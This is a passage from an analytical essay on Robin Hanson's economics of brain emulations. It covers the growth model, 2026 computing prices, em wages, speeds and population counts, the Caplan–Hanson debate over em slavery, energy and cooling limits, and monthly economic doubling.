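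Ignoring wear and tear matters less. If machines wore out at 20 percent a year, each would have to earn more to repay its owner, and there would be perhaps half as many workers at any given date. Their number would still grow at the same rate.

Perfect substitution is easier to accept for emulations than for most machines, though for physical work Hanson simply assumes a well-engineered body.

### Whether computers keep getting cheaper

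The steady fall in computer prices does more than anything else to produce the result. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. That is slightly better than Hanson assumed a quarter of a century earlier. Putting different rates into his equations, and leaving everything else alone, gives very different populations:

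| Price of computing | Output growth per year | Machine workers double in | One million machine workers after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4.3% | 16 years | 1.5 million |
| Halves every 4 years | 25% | 20 months | 67 million |
| Halves every 2 years (Hanson) | 45% | 10.4 months | 2.9 billion |
| Halves every 1.7 years (Epoch AI's trend) | 51% | 9 months | 9 billion |

With steady computer prices there is no population explosion, even though machines can do every job.

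The recent trend has also been uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These figures use the chips' theoretical peak performance, but performance on an actual workload also depends on memory and the links between chips. Memory became more expensive in 2026, and the International Monetary Fund found that this was contributing to higher goods prices in some advanced economies, as Hou Xintong reported in Yicai (2026).

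Rents on existing computers have risen, whereas Hanson's model implies they should fall. If new computers get cheaper at his rate, the rent on an existing one should drop by about 30 percent a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100, a chip then on sale for about three years, at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Hanson's assumptions imply a price of about $1.20 by October 2026, but by March 2026 it had risen to $2.35. In late November, Sing Tao Daily's *Nvidia Shares Halve While Rents on Older Chips Rise 60 Percent* (2026) still put the increase over the past year at nearly 60 percent, and mentioned tight credit as a possible cause. The newest reports suggest the opposite trend. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (2026) describes a sudden surplus of servers.

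A shortage like this can't happen in the model, where investors make more hardware as soon as it earns more than it costs. In a real shortage, there would be fewer machine workers than Hanson's equations imply, and each would have to earn more. The 2026 prices suggest that a boom in demand for machine labor could interrupt the fall in hardware prices that the boom depends on. They don't refute a long-run decline, since a year of high rents also pays for new chip factories.

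### The projected date of 2025

Hanson expected readers to find a doubling time of 18 months absurd. In reply, he cited his separate study of economic history, which at the time gave a median date of about 2025 for a shift to doubling every one to two years, though he said the uncertainties were large. He also noted the coincidence that, if long-steady price trends continued, computers as powerful as a brain would be cheap by about the same year.

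Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* treats history as a series of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. In the version revised in May 2000, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is heading for a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Hanson then supposes that the next mode will arrive after about as many doublings as earlier modes lasted, and that growth will speed up by about as large a factor as in earlier transitions. He has only two or three earlier transitions to base this on.

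The forecasts changed considerably between versions. In June 1998, Hanson's post *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested that a faster growth mode would begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time of one month to four years. The 2000 revision no longer gives 2025 as a median date. Its preferred model puts the next doubling time at about two weeks, shorter than the one month Hanson later expected in *The Age of Em*, and its possible dates include 1976, 1996, 2072 and 2120. Hanson also tested the method on data up to 1900. One form predicted that the economy would grow by a factor of 35 over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37. The form he preferred predicted only 22, mainly because it placed the shift to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the method was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

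Doubling every one to two years would mean annual growth of 41 to 100 percent. According to Hou, the IMF's October 2026 outlook puts world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives 3.1 percent for 2026. At those rates the economy takes 20 to 23 years to double, longer than the 16 years Hanson used for the time before machine workers.

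The event had a 50% chance of coming after the median date, so the passing of that date is only mild evidence against the historical projection. The changes between versions are a better reason to give the projection little weight. The growth model itself contains no date. Under it, growth stays ordinary as long as machine workers cost more than they would earn, and slow growth in 2025 and 2026 is consistent with that.

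## The Age of Em: wages, speeds and what counts as one worker

*The Age of Em*, which Hanson published in 2016 and revised in 2018, combines the wage argument and the growth model in one detailed scenario. Hanson expects a population of "many billions (and perhaps trillions) of ems", most of them in a few very dense cities. This estimate, from the *Introduction* and opening chapters, is the book's best-known number.

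That number covers every em in the world. At least one reviewer read it differently. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts possibly billions or even trillions of copies in each clan, Hanson's word for all the copies descended from one human. Hanson expects about a thousand large clans, so the reviewer's version makes the total up to a thousand times too big. Dividing Hanson's figure by a thousand gives each clan between several million and about a billion members, which fits his remark that a clan could coach its members using the experience of millions of similar copies.

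The opening chapters give a second figure, for the population of a single community. Foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people, farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is about the square of the one before, and squaring the population of a city of a million gives a trillion. But squaring the two ends of the metropolitan range gives anything from 10 billion to 100 trillion, and the pattern is based on only two steps. Hanson calls such regularities poorly understood and uses them only to suggest how big a change to expect. His case for a huge population depends instead on his claim about wages.

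### Wages within a factor of four of running cost

The argument in the 1994 essay required only "a few" willing uploads in each trade. In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of running cost by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 humans whose copies compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful "tweaks", or small adjustments to an emulated mind. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run, almost all wages would be between $2 and $8 an hour.

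Copies of the best worker in a trade can fill every job in it, so they can charge more than their running cost only if they are better than the next-best clan. If Maria drafts three contracts in the time Tom drafts two, and Tom's copies will work for $2 an hour, clients will pay Maria's copies up to $3 an hour.

Scanning more people narrows the gap between the best and the second best, but most of the narrowing happens by the time there are a thousand candidates. If ability follows a bell curve, the better of two people picked at random leads the other by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The best of ten leads the runner-up by about 0.5, and the best of a thousand by about 0.3. Trying a thousand possible tweaks, one at a time, on each of a thousand people gives a million combinations, and the best of a million leads by about 0.2.

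In some trades, output is far more unequal than a bell curve would predict, with a few stars producing most of what people want. Economists often describe such trades with a Pareto distribution, under which the ratio between the best and second-best workers doesn't shrink as more people enter. The factor of four still holds fairly well. If the share of people who are at least *x* times as productive as some baseline falls as 1/*x*², the best worker is more than four times as productive as the runner-up in only about 6 percent of trades. If it falls as 1/*x*, that happens in 25 percent. "Almost all wages" seems fair for ordinary office work and optimistic for trades with very big stars.

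The population estimate depends less on whether workers earn one or four times their running cost than on how strongly employers respond to cheap labor. Raising the wage from running cost to four times that level cuts the number of workers by a factor of sixteen under the square-root rule and by a factor of four under the inverse-proportion rule. With the average response in real labor markets, it cuts the number roughly in half.

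### Why a thousand clans would earn most of the wages

A firm that needs a thousand programmers could fill every position with copies of the best one if its workers were ems, so someone slightly better than everyone else could fill all the jobs in a trade instead of just one. Hanson told io9 that small gains in efficiency would displace far more workers than they do now. He expects the people who are copied most to be about as exceptional as Olympic medalists, billionaires and heads of state. If there were a thousand of them among eight billion people, they would be one in eight million.

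Large clans also have an advantage because everyone knows them. Hanson imagines people calling each big clan by a single name, such as "John", and members of the big clans knowing one another very well and discriminating against members of rarer clans. An employer who has worked with hundreds of Johns has a good idea of what the next one will be like. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the top clans to increase their share slowly, as employers learn which clan suits which job and some clans happen to accumulate more capital.

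The number of clans is a rough guess, and Hanson also considers a variation with many more of them. The number makes little difference to the headcount as long as the clans compete, because employers would hire the same number of lawyers at $3 an hour whether two clans supplied them or fifty. But a thousand clans spread over thousands of kinds of jobs could leave some occupations with only one or two serious suppliers, and Hanson expects clans to negotiate over labor as units. A clan in that position could keep its wages up by limiting its number of copies.

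### Why the typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human

The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so an em at a million times human speed costs a trillion times as much to run as one at a millionth of human speed. Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and he gives reasons why much slower or much faster ems would be less common.

Slow ems would have to keep retraining, because Hanson assumes that the economy doubles about every month and that jobs change as it grows. An em at human speed would see its trade transformed every few weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so an em can finish a long career before its job changes much. Hanson thinks an emulated brain can work for a few subjective centuries at most before it becomes too inflexible to compete.

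Very fast workers would have trouble talking to each other over long distances. Hanson calculates that ems at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. A light signal covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction. At 10,000 times human speed, the comfortable distance shrinks to 1.5 kilometres, which excludes most of the city. Hanson estimates that the common speed is within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. He expects the first ems to run at about human speed, and typical speeds to drift down later as cities spread out.

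A billion ems at 1,000 times human speed need as much hardware as a trillion at human speed, so estimates in "billions" and "trillions" can describe the same computers. If Hanson's figure means a trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed, they would do as much thinking as a quadrillion people and need 1,000 times as much hardware as a trillion ems at human speed.

### The slowest speed worth paying for

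Hanson also wanted to know how slowly an em could usefully run. He asked Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, for figures on the brain's memory and computing capacity. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how he used them.

Slowing an em down reduces the processing it needs but not the memory:

*cost of an em = speed × cost of processing at human speed + cost of memory*

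While processing is most of the bill, slowing down saves nearly in proportion. Once memory is most of the bill, slowing down saves very little. The slowest speed worth choosing is therefore around the point where the two costs are equal:

*slowest worthwhile speed = cost of memory ÷ cost of processing at human speed*

Nobody knows what processing and memory will cost in the age of ems. But their prices had been falling at roughly similar rates, so Hanson used the ratio between them at the time as a guess at the future ratio. He estimated a slowest speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth.

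In the middle case, an em at the slowest worthwhile speed costs two ten-billionths as much as one at human speed, half for processing and half for memory. Slowing it another tenfold would save only 45 percent. Grace points out that a mind running at this speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. (At the fast end of the range it would be about 14,000 years. Grace's post has a thousand, which looks like a slip.)

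The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 million. A rise in memory prices like the one in 2026 increases the slowest worthwhile speed, but even a tenfold rise would be small compared with that uncertainty.

### Spurs, retirees and backups

Hanson expects most of the ems running at any moment to be "spurs", copies that an em splits off to do one task. A spur often lasts about an hour, then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson's ems work about twelve hours in each subjective day, so a spur that ends instead of resting needs about half as much hardware time per hour of work. The disadvantage is that whatever the spur learned is lost to the job. Replying to a reader under Caplan's review of the book, Hanson said that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

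In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, gives an example that shows how hard it is to say what one worker is. A surgeon's em gets a good night's sleep, and her employer then saves a copy of her. A fresh copy starts operating, and when she tires, the employer deletes her and starts the saved copy again. At human speed, with eight-hour shifts, about 1,100 surgeons would work in that operating theatre in a year, one at a time, and each would remember having slept well the night before.

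Retirees increase the headcount much more. In another of Alexander's examples, it costs $100 a year to run an em at human speed, and a retiring em has saved $10. At 1 percent interest, the savings earn 10 cents a year, enough to run the em at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. At that speed, the retiree experiences about a week every twenty years. The hardware that runs one typical working em could run a million of these retirees. Hanson thinks the main threats to such a retirement would be wars, revolutions and low interest rates.

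Hanson estimates that ems can also afford to save a backup of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. At 1,000 times human speed, that is one backup every 0.3 seconds, or 288,000 per em per day.

To see how much this matters, take enough hardware to run one million ems around the clock at 1,000 times human speed.

| Way of counting | Headcount | Speed-weighted population |
|---|---|---|
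| Working ems at one moment | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Working ems plus retirees at a thousandth of human speed, who use 1 percent of the hardware | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Working ems plus retirees at a ten-billionth of human speed, who use 1 percent of the hardware | 50 quadrillion | just under 1 billion |
| Every one-hour spur that runs during a calendar day | 24 billion | 1 billion at any moment |
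| Every backup that the ems save during a calendar day | 288 billion | none, since backups don't run |

Every row assumes the same hardware, and the working ems do the same amount of work to within about 1 percent, but the headcount ranges from a million to 50 quadrillion. The backups are easy to leave out because a stored file does no work until someone starts it. Retirees are harder to leave out because they are awake, though barely, and someone who cares about each individual would presumably want to count them.

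Hanson's "many billions" seems to be the number of ems running at one moment, but he doesn't specify in that passage whether it includes retirees. If it does, a population in the trillions could consist almost entirely of retired ems, and we could infer very little from it about the size of the labor force.

### Whether ems would be docile slaves

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, disagreed with him about who would be copied. In his review, he argued that employers who could choose would copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and that most ems would effectively be slaves.

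Caplan (2016) argues that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would control which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to. Self-interest would then lead owners to enslave ems, unless they couldn't tell how much a worker could do. He argues that copying removes this difficulty, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they produce, and demand the same from all the others on pain of torture. Owners would also select ems for docility, so they would have little reason to fear a rebellion.

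Harsh quotas are wasteful unless the owner knows what workers can do. Caplan (2016) had earlier pointed out that an owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile loses nine tenths of the workforce. With near-identical copies, the owner can set a quota that all of them can just about meet. As evidence that fear works even in difficult jobs, Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He doesn't find this future horrifying, because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

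In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson answers with the economic history of slavery. Owners used pain and close control mostly for simple, visible work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. Slaves in cities, households and skilled trades often had more freedom and kept part of what they earned, because their owners needed care and initiative. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects debt or ordinary employment to work better than slavery. The first scans would also destroy the original brain, and he expects them to come from successful volunteers in a world that bans slavery. These volunteers would be unlikely to agree if they expected to wake up enslaved.

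Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of Hanson's review were simply wrong. The review put slaves at about 10 percent of the US South's population, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million in the slave states, about a third of everyone living there. So slavery can be a normal way to organize a large economy, though the South's economy was mostly plantations, which supports Hanson's point about simple work.

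Hanson makes a better argument about docility in *My Caplan Turing Test*. He reasons that owners would put docility first only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Either the rebellions or the extreme docility would then make slaves worse value than free workers, at least in jobs that take creativity or persuasion. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, added that typical ems run so fast that a human owner who checks on them once a day is checking about once every three years of their lives. The owner could appoint ems as overseers, but would then have to trust them.

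Hanson also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since an owner gains only the difference between what the work sells for and what the slave costs to run. This is convincing when wages are close to running cost, but less so at the top of Hanson's range, where an em who costs $2 an hour to run produces work worth $8. An owner could keep up to $6 of that, three times the running cost, and might own a million copies. Competition between owners would shrink the margin, but under Hanson's wage estimate some of it could last.

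Whether ems would be docile slaves matters a great deal for how they would live, but much less for how many there would be. Caplan (2016) thought that if they were, at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson replied that fast population growth, low wages, spurs and cheap training don't depend on how robot-like the ems are. He seems to be right, because an owner will pay for hardware to run another slave as long as the slave's work sells for more than the hardware costs, and a free em will rent hardware on the same condition. Slavery might even raise the number of ems, because an owner doesn't need to find people willing to live as copies at that wage.

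Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the 23 passages Caplan had picked, set four aside and counted 12 real disagreements among the other 19. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would have no real personalities. The rest were about computer security, innovation, cities and who would own the wealth. None of the 12 was about how many ems there would be or how little they would earn.

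### How long the ems would stay human

Alexander accepts most of the scenario but doubts that it would stay recognizably human for long, because he thinks the tweaks would go much further than Hanson expects. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and some antidepressants suppress sexual desire. Em makers wouldn't have to worry about side effects on the body, and could test a tweak on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. They could keep a worker on a perfected stimulant all the time, or give the boss a switch for the worker's feelings of reward, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. He sees this as a step toward an economy that no longer serves anyone, in which automated companies make goods only for other automated companies.

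Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are at work. Breaks improve productivity even in motivated workers, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and people who build relationships often do better than those who only complete their tasks. He noted that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the kind of person an em economy would copy more or less as he is. But Hanson was defending only the early em era and said he could offer no long-term assurances.

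Hanson's examples are mostly about what makes a person productive over months or years. A spur that exists for one hour doesn't need a break, and it has no time to make friends or to benefit from an idle thought about next year's work. Employers could drug every spur without changing much about the long-lived ems who plan and learn. Since Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs, Alexander could be right about most of the population even if Hanson is right about ems with long careers.

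Tweaks to emulated brains could also change the number of ems. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex for engineers to reorganize usefully, so every em costs about as much to run as an emulation of a whole brain. If a task used only half of a brain and engineers could switch off the rest, the same hardware might run twice as many workers, though each would be less than a full emulation of a person.

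## The Age of Em: energy, cooling and the growth of the population

Hanson's ems would use a great deal of power, and nearly all of it would end up as heat in a few crowded cities. The number of minds a city or a planet can hold therefore depends on how much energy each mind uses. Hanson expects ems to run on reversible computers, and so to use far less energy than a biological brain does at the same speed. Engineers have only begun to bring such computers out of the laboratory.

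### Computing without erasing

Ordinary computers constantly erase information. If a circuit adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, nobody can tell from the result whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. The nanomechanical computers in the 1994 essay would still be well above this limit, using about as much energy per instruction as the minimum needed to erase 20,000 bits.

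A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step. It copies out its answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears its working memory without erasing anything. The physicist Richard Feynman concluded that there is no theoretical minimum to the energy such a machine could use, according to American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards*.

The drawback is that the gates, the switches that do the computing, have to change state slowly. Hanson (2013) explains in *A Future Of Pipes* that a gate running at half the speed erases half as many bits per operation. He expected ordinary chips to reach the Landauer limit around 2035. After that, only reversible designs could reduce computing's energy use.

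Ems are harder to run reversibly than a calculation with a beginning and an end. An em who has sent a message can't simply undo the thinking behind it, because the recipient has a copy. Hanson had already asked in *Reversible Agents* (1992) whether machines that see, talk and pursue goals must waste extra energy for this reason. In *The Age of Em*, ems coordinate to reverse their messages within an agreed period. Messages to humans, who can't reverse them, would presumably still use the usual amount of energy.

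### Why half the money goes to energy

Suppose a firm rents *N* processors and runs each at speed *s*, so that it gets *N* × *s* units of computing, which Hanson calls value, *V*. Each processor costs *p* to rent, whatever its speed. Energy and cooling cost more at higher speeds: a processor running twice as fast does twice as many operations and wastes twice as much energy on each, so its energy bill is four times as large. If the bill at speed 1 is *q*, the total cost *C* is:

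*C = pN + qNs²*

Dividing by *V* gives the cost of one unit of computing:

*C ÷ V = p/s + qs*

Running faster spreads the rent over more computing but wastes more energy. The cost is lowest where the two terms are equal, at *s* = √(*p*/*q*). At that speed a unit of computing costs 2√(*pq*), and half of that pays for energy and cooling, whatever the two prices are.

For example, let a processor rent for $100 a year and use $1 of energy a year at speed 1. The best speed is then 10, and a unit of computing costs $20, of which $10 is energy. If a mind at human speed needs 10 units (also an invented figure), a budget of $1 million a year pays for 5,000 minds:

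| Processor speed | Hardware cost per unit | Energy cost per unit | Total per unit | Human-speed minds for $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | $5 | $25 | 4,000 |
| 10 | $10 | $10 | $20 | 5,000 |
| 20 | $5 | $20 | $25 | 4,000 |
| 40 | $2.50 | $40 | $42.50 | 2,353 |

Hanson expects emulation hardware to be very parallel, so an em can think fast even on slow processors by spreading its thinking over more of them. The same $1 million pays for five minds at 1,000 times human speed. An em in a hurry could also run its existing processors at double speed for a while, but it would pay two and a half times as much for twice as much thinking.

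Today's chips are far from this balance. An H100 rented for $2.35 an hour in March 2026 and uses perhaps 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, including cooling.

Hanson's growth model leaves out energy, but the square root in the formula means that the cost of a mind falls more slowly than the price of hardware when energy costs stay the same. If the rent on a processor falls from $100 to $25, the best speed drops to 5 and a unit costs $10, so the budget pays for only twice as many minds. If hardware prices halve every two years, the cost of a mind therefore halves every four years. With that slower decline, a million machine workers in the growth model become 67 million after ten years instead of 2.9 billion. Cheaper power or more efficient gates would make up some of the difference, but they would make up all of it only if energy costs fell as fast as hardware prices.

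### Pipes and the size of cities

Heat leaves a city through its surface. A city twice as wide, deep and tall has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it might seem that a big enough city of computers would overheat.

Hanson argues that branching pipes can keep a large em city cool. Large pipes can carry cool water or air into the city and split into smaller ones until they pass close to every processor, and a matching set can carry the warm fluid out. With a good branching design, the share of space that pipes take up grows with the logarithm of the city's volume, so each doubling of the volume adds the same small amount. The pressure needed to push the fluid through also grows with the logarithm of the volume.

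The benefits of size grow faster than the share of space taken by pipes. Economists often model a city's output as its activity raised to a power slightly above one, because people who work near each other are more productive. Suppose that power is 1.1, pipes fill half the city, and each doubling of the city's size adds half a percentage point to their share. After ten doublings, the city is about a thousand times larger and pipes fill 55 percent of it. Each cubic metre of city now holds a tenth less hardware, but each piece of hardware produces about twice as much.

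Animals are a possible counterexample. Their energy use rises only as about the three-quarter power of their weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses a tenth as much energy per kilogram. The physicist Geoffrey West attributes this to the limits of blood vessels. If the same rule applied to em cities, a city 10,000 times larger could run only a tenth as many minds per cubic metre. In *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson doubts West's explanation, and says that if it is right, evolution must have missed better designs that engineers now know. That is possible, but his argument then depends on pipes that nobody has built at the scale of a city.

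His claim that pipes would fill about half of the city is weaker. The formula gives half of the money to energy and cooling together, and some of that pays for generating power, often somewhere else. Pipes would take up half the volume only if power is cheap and the cost of cooling is mostly the cost of space. Still, the general direction looks right. Yicai's *IEA Warns of Sharply Rising Electricity Demand* (2026) quotes industry insiders who say data centers are moving from air to liquid cooling.

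Hanson says this requires big reservoirs of cool water or air near the city. In the book, pipes may bring in a slurry of ice and take out water near boiling. A kilogram of ice that melts and heats to near boiling absorbs about four and a half times as much heat as a kilogram of water that warms by 40 degrees. But freezers have to make the ice, and they release heat too.

Pipes only move heat out of the city, and the planet must then radiate it into space. At the 1994 essay's 0.06 watts per human-speed mind, a trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed would use 60 terawatts, about three times what humanity uses now, and warm the planet only slightly. If running a mind at human speed took 20 watts, as it does in a brain, the same population would use 20,000 terawatts and warm the planet by ten degrees or more. Hanson's largest population is therefore possible on Earth only with hardware much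 more efficient than brains.

### A doubling every month

Hanson's growth model gave a doubling time of 18 months. In the book, he chooses one month. He expects such fast growth mainly because em factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, whereas today a firm can double its equipment in a year but has to wait two decades for new people. He doesn't think the speed of ems adds much, since faster ems need more hardware.

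Bill Woolsey, a reader, asked what an em economy would produce. Hanson replied in the comments at Econlib (2016) that it would mostly produce what ems need to exist: computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Output growth would therefore largely be growth in the number of minds the economy can support.

The month comes from rough comparisons with 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If those parts took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

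Hanson also repeats his earlier comparison with past growth eras. In his rounded figures for the book, farming made growth 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three and twelve weeks. A month is a reasonable choice from these numbers, but they come from only two transitions, and Hanson calls the predictions "fantastic".

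At one doubling a month, the economy grows 4,096-fold in a year and about 17 million-fold (2²⁴) in two. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, and the economy would end up 4,096 times larger after two years than after one. His historical pattern suggests an even shorter era, since each earlier one lasted only seven to ten doublings, and ten doublings would make the economy about a thousand times larger.

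In *Variations*, as in the growth model, the speed-weighted population grows faster than the economy because an em's pay falls along with the cost of computing. If total pay doubles while the running cost of a mind falls by 20 percent, the economy can employ two and a half times as many human-speed minds. If that happened every month for two years, the economy would grow 17 million-fold and the speed-weighted population about 3.6 billion-fold. The headcount would grow faster still if typical speeds gradually fell, as Hanson expects.

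This makes it hard to give a single figure for the em population. If the population doubles every month, a billion ems become a trillion in ten months, so "many billions" and "trillions" may describe the same world at the start and end of one year.

Growth at this rate also quickly uses up the planet's heat budget. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, the 60 terawatts used by a trillion fast ems would rise in eleven months to equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Making every mind a thousand times more efficient would postpone this by ten months. A reader of Hanson's blog estimated that an economy doubling monthly could surround the Sun with thin solar cells in about two years, and offered this as a reason to think ems would spread into space early. But Hanson expects them to stay on Earth because space travel is so slow for fast minds, in which case the monthly doublings would have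 to end soon.

### Caplan's disbelief

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". In his review, he granted that the 3D printers had some superficial appeal but argued that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning alone could stop such growth, as could shortages of land or natural resources. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He gave the historical comparison no weight because, he argued, almost all fantastic claims are false. In a later summary, he wrote that the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, and in *Hanson's Predictions* he estimated that ems would add a few percentage points to annual growth.

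Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument against the earlier jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation and other obstacles to delay the em economy too, and the book is about what happens afterwards. He also asked whether such obstacles could last forever when the first city or nation to remove them might dominate the world.

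Two readers of Caplan's summary took Hanson's side. Elias Hakansson pointed out that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that em politics would run 1,000 times faster too. Yudkowsky argued that Caplan could rule out a doubling within a year only if he knew why molecular nanotechnology or very advanced biotechnology was impossible.

Hanson's answer works well against zoning but less well against physical bottlenecks, because the slowest essential part of production sets the pace. In the 3D printer example, the slow half of the parts takes 30 of the 33 days. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines, and found that the time needed to self-replicate rises with about the fourth root of mass. If a 10-kilogram printer takes five weeks, a 100,000-tonne factory on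 the same trend takes more than five years. Factories needn't follow a trend drawn mostly from living things, since many machines can work on one building at once. But the trend is a good reason not to assume that a chip plant can copy itself as fast as a desktop printer.

Energy also limits growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays by djbinder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, points out that an economy running on solar panels can grow only as fast as the panels generate the energy used to make them. For the economy to double every month, the panels would have to do this within about six weeks, but today's panels take about a year.

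Another essay in the series calculates that a humanoid robot costing $30,000 would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock at $30 an hour. This suggests a very fast doubling only if wages stay near today's level. At $3 an hour, the robot would take more than a year to pay for itself, and Hanson expects wages to fall much further.

Other forecasts of very fast growth are mostly slower than Hanson's. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that if AI did all the thinking, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and eventually every few days or weeks with nanotechnology. On those figures, Hanson's doubling time of a month would require manufacturing methods that don't exist yet. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) weighs the arguments for growth about ten times faster than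 today's, or roughly 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in a little over two and a half years.

Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites long-range projections in which growth keeps declining in most countries, and describes economists like Hanson as outliers. But these projections extend current trends, so they are weak evidence about a world where factories can make workers.

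Caplan's figure is hard to defend for a world with cheap ems. In Hanson's growth model, growth stays within a few percentage points of today's only if computing almost stops getting cheaper. A doubling time between several months and a few years seems easier to believe than either man's estimate, and Hanson has since allowed for slower growth. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he has the economy doubling "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade. The doubling time matters a great deal for the population. Over two years, the economy grows 17 million-fold if it doubles every month, 64-fold if it doubles every four months, and only fourfold if it doubles every year.

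### What limits new computing in 2026

The AI boom shows how fast the present economy can add computing when buyers will pay very high prices for it. In its November *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (reported in Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If their use doubled every month instead of once in about four years, then after about six months they would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates.

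Power grids limit the growth of AI data centers more than money does. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the spending behind this growth at $4 trillion and identifies grids, not AI chips, as the bottleneck. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak. According to Eastmoney's *IEA: Surge in Data Center Investment Could Overwhelm Global Grids* (2026), the planned data centers in some of the main markets would together need more power than those markets now use at peak demand.

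The IEA also warned that the rapid expansion of AI hardware is disrupting equipment supply chains, as Kitson reports. Memory and capacity for chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one working unit, are both in short supply. Even with a site, a permit and a grid connection, a firm can't run more minds without the memory to hold them.

The number of ems the planned electricity could support depends almost entirely on the hardware. A thousand terawatt-hours a year is a steady 114 gigawatts. If all of it went to emulations, it could run 1.9 trillion human-speed minds at 0.06 watts each, 5.7 billion at the 20 watts a human brain uses, or 114 million at a kilowatt.

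The first few doublings would probably take years, even if later ones took months. Hanson could fairly answer that today's bottlenecks belong to an economy of human planners and builders, since ems could design a substation in an afternoon and staff every construction site around the clock. But the first ems would have to start with the grids, chip plants and transformer factories that humans had already built, and a gigawatt data center now takes about two years to finish.

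## The computing one emulated brain needs, from the 2008 roadmap to a 2026 count

Every estimate of the emulated population depends on the computing one mind needs. When existing hardware sets the limit, the population is the total computing available divided by this figure. When the market or the power supply sets the limit, the figure determines what each copy costs to run and how much power it uses. Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions per second in 1994. Some later estimates for emulating a human brain exceed 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

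### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible emulations of the brain by level of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second.

The coarsest level with a computing estimate treats each group of neurons as a single unit. The next level, a spiking network, models every neuron as a simple device that sends a pulse, or spike, when its combined inputs reach a threshold. The electrophysiology level divides each neuron into compartments, short stretches of the cell with their own voltage, and calculates the electric currents in each one 10,000 times a second. The next level adds metabolism by tracking the amounts of about a hundred chemicals in every compartment. Further levels add proteins and finally single molecules.

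The roadmap gives two dates for when a $1 million machine would be fast enough. One is based on the assumption that computing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the other on tenfold growth every 6.4 years, as for ordinary computers.

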